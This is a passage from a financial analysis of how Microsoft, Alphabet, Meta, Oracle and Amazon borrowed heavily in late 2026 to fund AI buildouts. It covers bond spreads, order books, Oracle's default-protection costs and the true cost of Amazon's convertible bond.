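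That is a loss of around 6% in less than four months, or 4% after counting interest. Less than a quarter of the fall in price came from Amazon's wider spread. An investor who bought a 30-year Treasury on the same day would also have lost money.

### Four companies, $67 billion

The hyperscalers returned to the bond market together at the end of October, just as their results were upsetting shareholders. Azhar (2026) reports in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* that investors had sold Meta's shares after it burned cash for the first time in more than a decade, and then Alphabet's after it burned $9.07 billion in a quarter. Technology shares fell again on 30 October, after results from Amazon and the chipmaker Intel.

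Press reports put the hyperscalers' bond sales over the following week or so at $67 billion, and the companies' filings support that figure. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026), a newsletter article that links to each company's SEC filings, counts $50 billion and €15 billion in bonds from four companies between 29 October and 5 November. The euro bonds were worth about $17 billion at that week's exchange rate.

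| Date priced | Borrower | S&P rating | Amount | Spread on a long bond (basis points) | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Microsoft | AAA | $25 billion | T + 95 (due 2056) | More than 4 |
| 2 November | Alphabet | AA+ | €6 billion | Euro swaps + 185 (due 2045) | 2.8 |
| 2 November | Oracle | BBB- | $10 billion | About T + 360 at price talk (20 years) | – |
| 3 November | Meta | AA- | $15 billion | T + 220 (due 2056) | 3.9 at the peak |
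| 4 November | Meta | AA- | €9 billion | Euro swaps + 263 (due 2044) | 5.9 |

The euro spreads use a different benchmark, the euro swap rate, so they can't be set directly against the dollar ones.

Microsoft got the best terms. It hadn't sold bonds in the US for more than nine years, and it was the only one of the five that still expected to bring in more cash than it spent. Söderlund (2026) reports in *Storslam för Microsoft* that orders came to more than four times the amount on offer.

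Even so, Microsoft seems to have paid about as large a concession as Amazon did in July. Its new bond due in 2056 sold at a spread of 95 basis points, 21 more than its old bond due in 2057. Bank of America had estimated Amazon's concession at 18 to 21 basis points on its longest notes. The 21 points for Microsoft is probably a little too high, because the old bond has a coupon of only 4.5% and was trading at about 78% of face value. Its holders could claim the full face value in a default, so they have less to lose than holders of a new bond and may accept a smaller spread.

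A concession anywhere near that size is striking for Microsoft, which has the highest possible credit rating and so few bonds outstanding that investors can't have already held too much of its debt. More likely, they were demanding extra yield because of the total amount of AI debt, or because they expected other companies to sell bonds in the days that followed.

According to Atkins, Microsoft sold ten-year notes at 85 basis points over Treasuries in 2017. In October it paid 65, while spending more than $50 billion a quarter on capital expenditure.

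### Why did Meta get more orders than Alphabet?

Orders for Meta's dollar bond sale peaked at $58 billion for $15 billion of bonds, a ratio of 3.9, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). The peak ratio for its previous sale, in April, was 3.8.

Orders fell from $96 billion in April to $58 billion in November, and the ratio held up only because Meta was selling $10 billion less. Investors also got much better terms. Even after the banks cut the spread on the longest bond by 30 basis points during the day, it was 220, nearly 90 more than Meta had paid in April. That extra spread costs Meta almost $9 million a year on every $1 billion borrowed for 30 years. Amazon's 30-year spread had risen by only 5 basis points between March and July.

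The euro sales on either side of that deal show how much orders depend on price. Meta drew €53 billion of orders, the most any company had attracted in euros, for €9 billion of bonds. Two days earlier, Alphabet, which had higher ratings and paid narrower spreads, had drawn about €17 billion of orders for €6 billion of bonds. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, finds that Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide as Alphabet's at similar maturities.

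Alphabet also had to pay clearly wider spreads than on the euro bonds it had sold in May, according to 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026), which blames a selloff in credit markets over the speed of AI spending. Kitson (2026), in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, nonetheless took the orders as a sign of strong interest.

Meta was responsible for some of its extra borrowing cost. S&P had lowered the outlook on its rating to negative on 30 October, meaning a downgrade had become more likely. Meta had also just expanded plans for a share sale that could raise $97.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). A share sale protects lenders, but lenders can also infer from one of that size how much money the company thinks it will need. Moody's, however, kept a stable outlook on its Aa3 rating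 because it expected Meta to keep holding more cash than debt.

Rijo (2026) calculates in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* that the euro bonds will cost Meta about €479 million a year. Meta had planned to raise about $20 billion across the two currencies but raised $25.1 billion.

### Oracle's debt kept getting riskier

Oracle paid the highest interest rate by a wide margin. Three companies sold dollar bonds that week, and each sold one due in 2046. Moltzen lists the interest rates on those bonds as 6.15% for Microsoft, 7.35% for Meta and 8.65% for Oracle. On every $1 billion borrowed, Oracle pays $25 million a year more than Microsoft.

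S&P gives Oracle its lowest investment-grade rating, one step above junk. 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026) reports that Oracle launched the bonds a few days after announcing new capital spending plans. At the same time, it sold $10 billion of new shares at $116 each. That was 11.2% below the previous Friday's close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

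Days before its $20 billion sale, Oracle had promised investors a cap on new fundraising through 2030. *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the sale used up the whole allowance. Taken at face value, this should have been good for the bonds, because Oracle now had no reason to sell more for years. Oracle's promise was a much stronger version of the message that accompanied Amazon's July sale.

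Lenders don't seem to have been reassured. Five years of default protection on Oracle cost 189 basis points a year on 17 July and about 275 by the end of October. Moltzen reports that on 30 November, protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $1 million upfront plus $100,000 a year. Spread over five years, with an allowance for interest and for the chance that a default ends the contract early, the upfront payment is worth roughly another $250,000 a year, which brings the total to about 350 basis points a year.

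That price implies a 26% chance of default within five years, up from 15%, using the same calculation as for the July figures. Both numbers overstate the real risk, but the increase is far too large for a surplus of bonds alone to explain, and Oracle's bonds were still weakening in early December. The price of protection against a Meta default had also risen, but only from 76 basis points to 116 by the end of October.

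Alphabet, meanwhile, kept finding new lenders. In mid-November it sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, and demand was heavy (*Anleger reißen sich um die ersten Asien-Anleihen von Alphabet*, 2026). A week later it raised C$6 billion ($4.19 billion) in a Canadian bond sale (Reuters, *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering*, 2026).

### Why Amazon's 0.75% bond isn't cheap debt

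On 1 December, Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible bonds with an interest rate of 0.75%. Its three-year notes in July had paid 4.60%, and Treasury yields had risen since. Investors accepted the lower rate because they can exchange convertible bonds for Amazon shares.

According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026), each $1,000 bond converts into 2.9306 shares, so a holder who converts is in effect paying $341.23 a share, 30% above the day's closing price of $262.48. If the shares are below that price when the bonds mature in January 2030, holders will take their $1,000 back. At $400 a share, they will convert, because the 2.9306 shares will be worth $1,172.

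Each $1,000 therefore buys an ordinary bond with a very low coupon and an option to buy Amazon shares at a fixed price. Suppose Amazon would have paid 5% on an ordinary bond of the same length. Microsoft had just paid 5.20% for five years. Discounted at 5%, interest of $7.50 a year for just over three years and $1,000 at the end are worth about $879. Buyers must have valued the option at the remaining $121, or about $1.6 billion across the whole sale.

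Amazon pays about $550 million a year less in interest than it would on ordinary bonds. In exchange, it gives bondholders an option worth $1.6 billion. If the shares rise far enough, Amazon must either issue new shares below their market price or pay out the difference in cash, and existing shareholders bear the cost.

Amazon spent $1.385 billion of the proceeds to limit that cost. It bought options on its own shares, known as "capped calls", from banks. These pay Amazon roughly what it owes bondholders above $1,000 on each bond, as long as the share price is no higher than $524.96, twice the price on the day of the sale. The table shows how this works for one $1,000 bond, leaving out interest.

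| Share price at maturity | Bondholder receives | Capped call pays Amazon | Net cost to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $400 | $1,172 | $172 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $1,465 | $465 | $1,000 |
| $600 | $1,758 | $538 | $1,220 |

With this protection, the bond is close to an ordinary loan. After paying for the capped calls and about $40 million of fees, Amazon has $11.6 billion to spend. It pays $97.5 million of interest a year and $13 billion at maturity. That is an effective interest rate of about 4.6%, provided the shares finish at or below $524.96.

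So the true cost is around 4.6% a year, not 0.75%, and Amazon saves roughly $50 million a year compared with a 5% bond. It gets that saving in exchange for the part of the option it didn't buy back. If the shares reached $600, the bonds would cost Amazon an extra $2.9 billion. That would require the company to more than double in value in three years, and its shareholders would presumably accept the cost.

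The option in a convertible bond is worth more when the share price swings widely, so volatile stock markets help companies that sell convertibles. Amazon announced the sale on the morning of 1 December, according to Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026), after weeks of sharp falls and recoveries in technology shares. A Morningstar headline four days earlier referred to a "tech bear market".

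### Did Amazon keep its word?

The message in July was that Amazon had finished its dollar funding for 2026 and that any further dollar sale would be "opportunistic". The September bonds didn't conflict with that because they were in sterling. The convertible was in dollars, came less than five months after the July sale and was more than half its size.

Amazon can argue that this borrowing fell under its exception for "opportunistic" deals, since the effective rate was below that of an ordinary bond. But the company's free cash flow had fallen to minus $42.4 billion by then, so it is hard to believe that the attractive terms were the only reason. An investor who had read only that Amazon planned no more debt for the rest of the year would have been badly misled.

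Amazon's choice of a convertible spared the investors who had complained in July. The bonds mature in three years, so they did not add to the supply of long-term bonds that had hurt the market. Amazon sold them privately to large institutions. Funds that specialize in convertibles buy much of this kind of debt, while insurers and ordinary bond funds buy 30-year notes. The sale still leaves July's bondholders slightly worse off, because the convertible ranks equally with their notes and in a default they would have to share with the holders of another $13 billion of debt.

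The sterling bonds and the convertible brought Amazon's 2026 borrowing to about $111 billion. Amazon may use some of the new money to repay old debt. Moltzen lists $5.25 billion of Amazon bonds due in 2027, including $1.25 billion on which the company pays only 1.2% a year in interest.

### The rest of the market stayed calm

Spreads on other companies' bonds barely widened. The average investment-grade spread was about 76 basis points when Amazon sold its July notes, and Brill put it in the high 70s in an article published on 30 November. Meta's 30-year spread had risen since April by more than the entire investment-grade average.

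Brill's figure may be a few weeks old. The article says Microsoft hadn't issued any debt in 2026, but Microsoft did so on 29 October, and the article's totals for Meta and Oracle leave out their November sales. The figure therefore might not reflect a general selloff in November. Still, Alphabet's sales that month suggest highly rated companies had no difficulty finding buyers.

The calm is more surprising because so much of the new debt was for AI. The Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, which Moltzen quotes, estimates that borrowing related to advanced computing made up about 31% of the bonds that investment-grade companies outside finance sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Other companies were borrowing heavily too. Atkins counts ten sales in 2026 among the 21 largest ever, including $30 billion from the media company Skydance.

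Investors probably kept buying mainly because yields were high. Brill notes that investment-grade yields were near the top fifth of their range over the past decade, mostly because Treasury yields were high.

The hyperscalers also make up too little of the index to move it much. Even if their spreads widened by 50 basis points, the index's average spread would probably rise by only 2 or 3 basis points, which is about as much as it did rise.

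### Did anyone fail to borrow?

Hyperscalers completed every bond sale they attempted between July and early December, and none announced a spending cut because of borrowing costs. Alphabet reaffirmed on 28 October that it would spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion. Microsoft told investors that its spending would accelerate the following year. Amazon kept its estimate at about $220 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*.

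Companies rarely announce projects they decide not to start, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The change in funding sources was clearer. In the first half of the year, the hyperscalers had mostly sold ordinary bonds in dollars and a few large foreign currencies. By December, Amazon had turned to convertibles, Alphabet to Hong Kong and Singapore, and Meta and Oracle to their shareholders.

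Oracle came closest to a limit on its borrowing. It was paying 8.65% on 20-year debt and had sold shares well below their recent price. Another downgrade from S&P would take its rating below investment grade, where many bond funds aren't allowed to buy.
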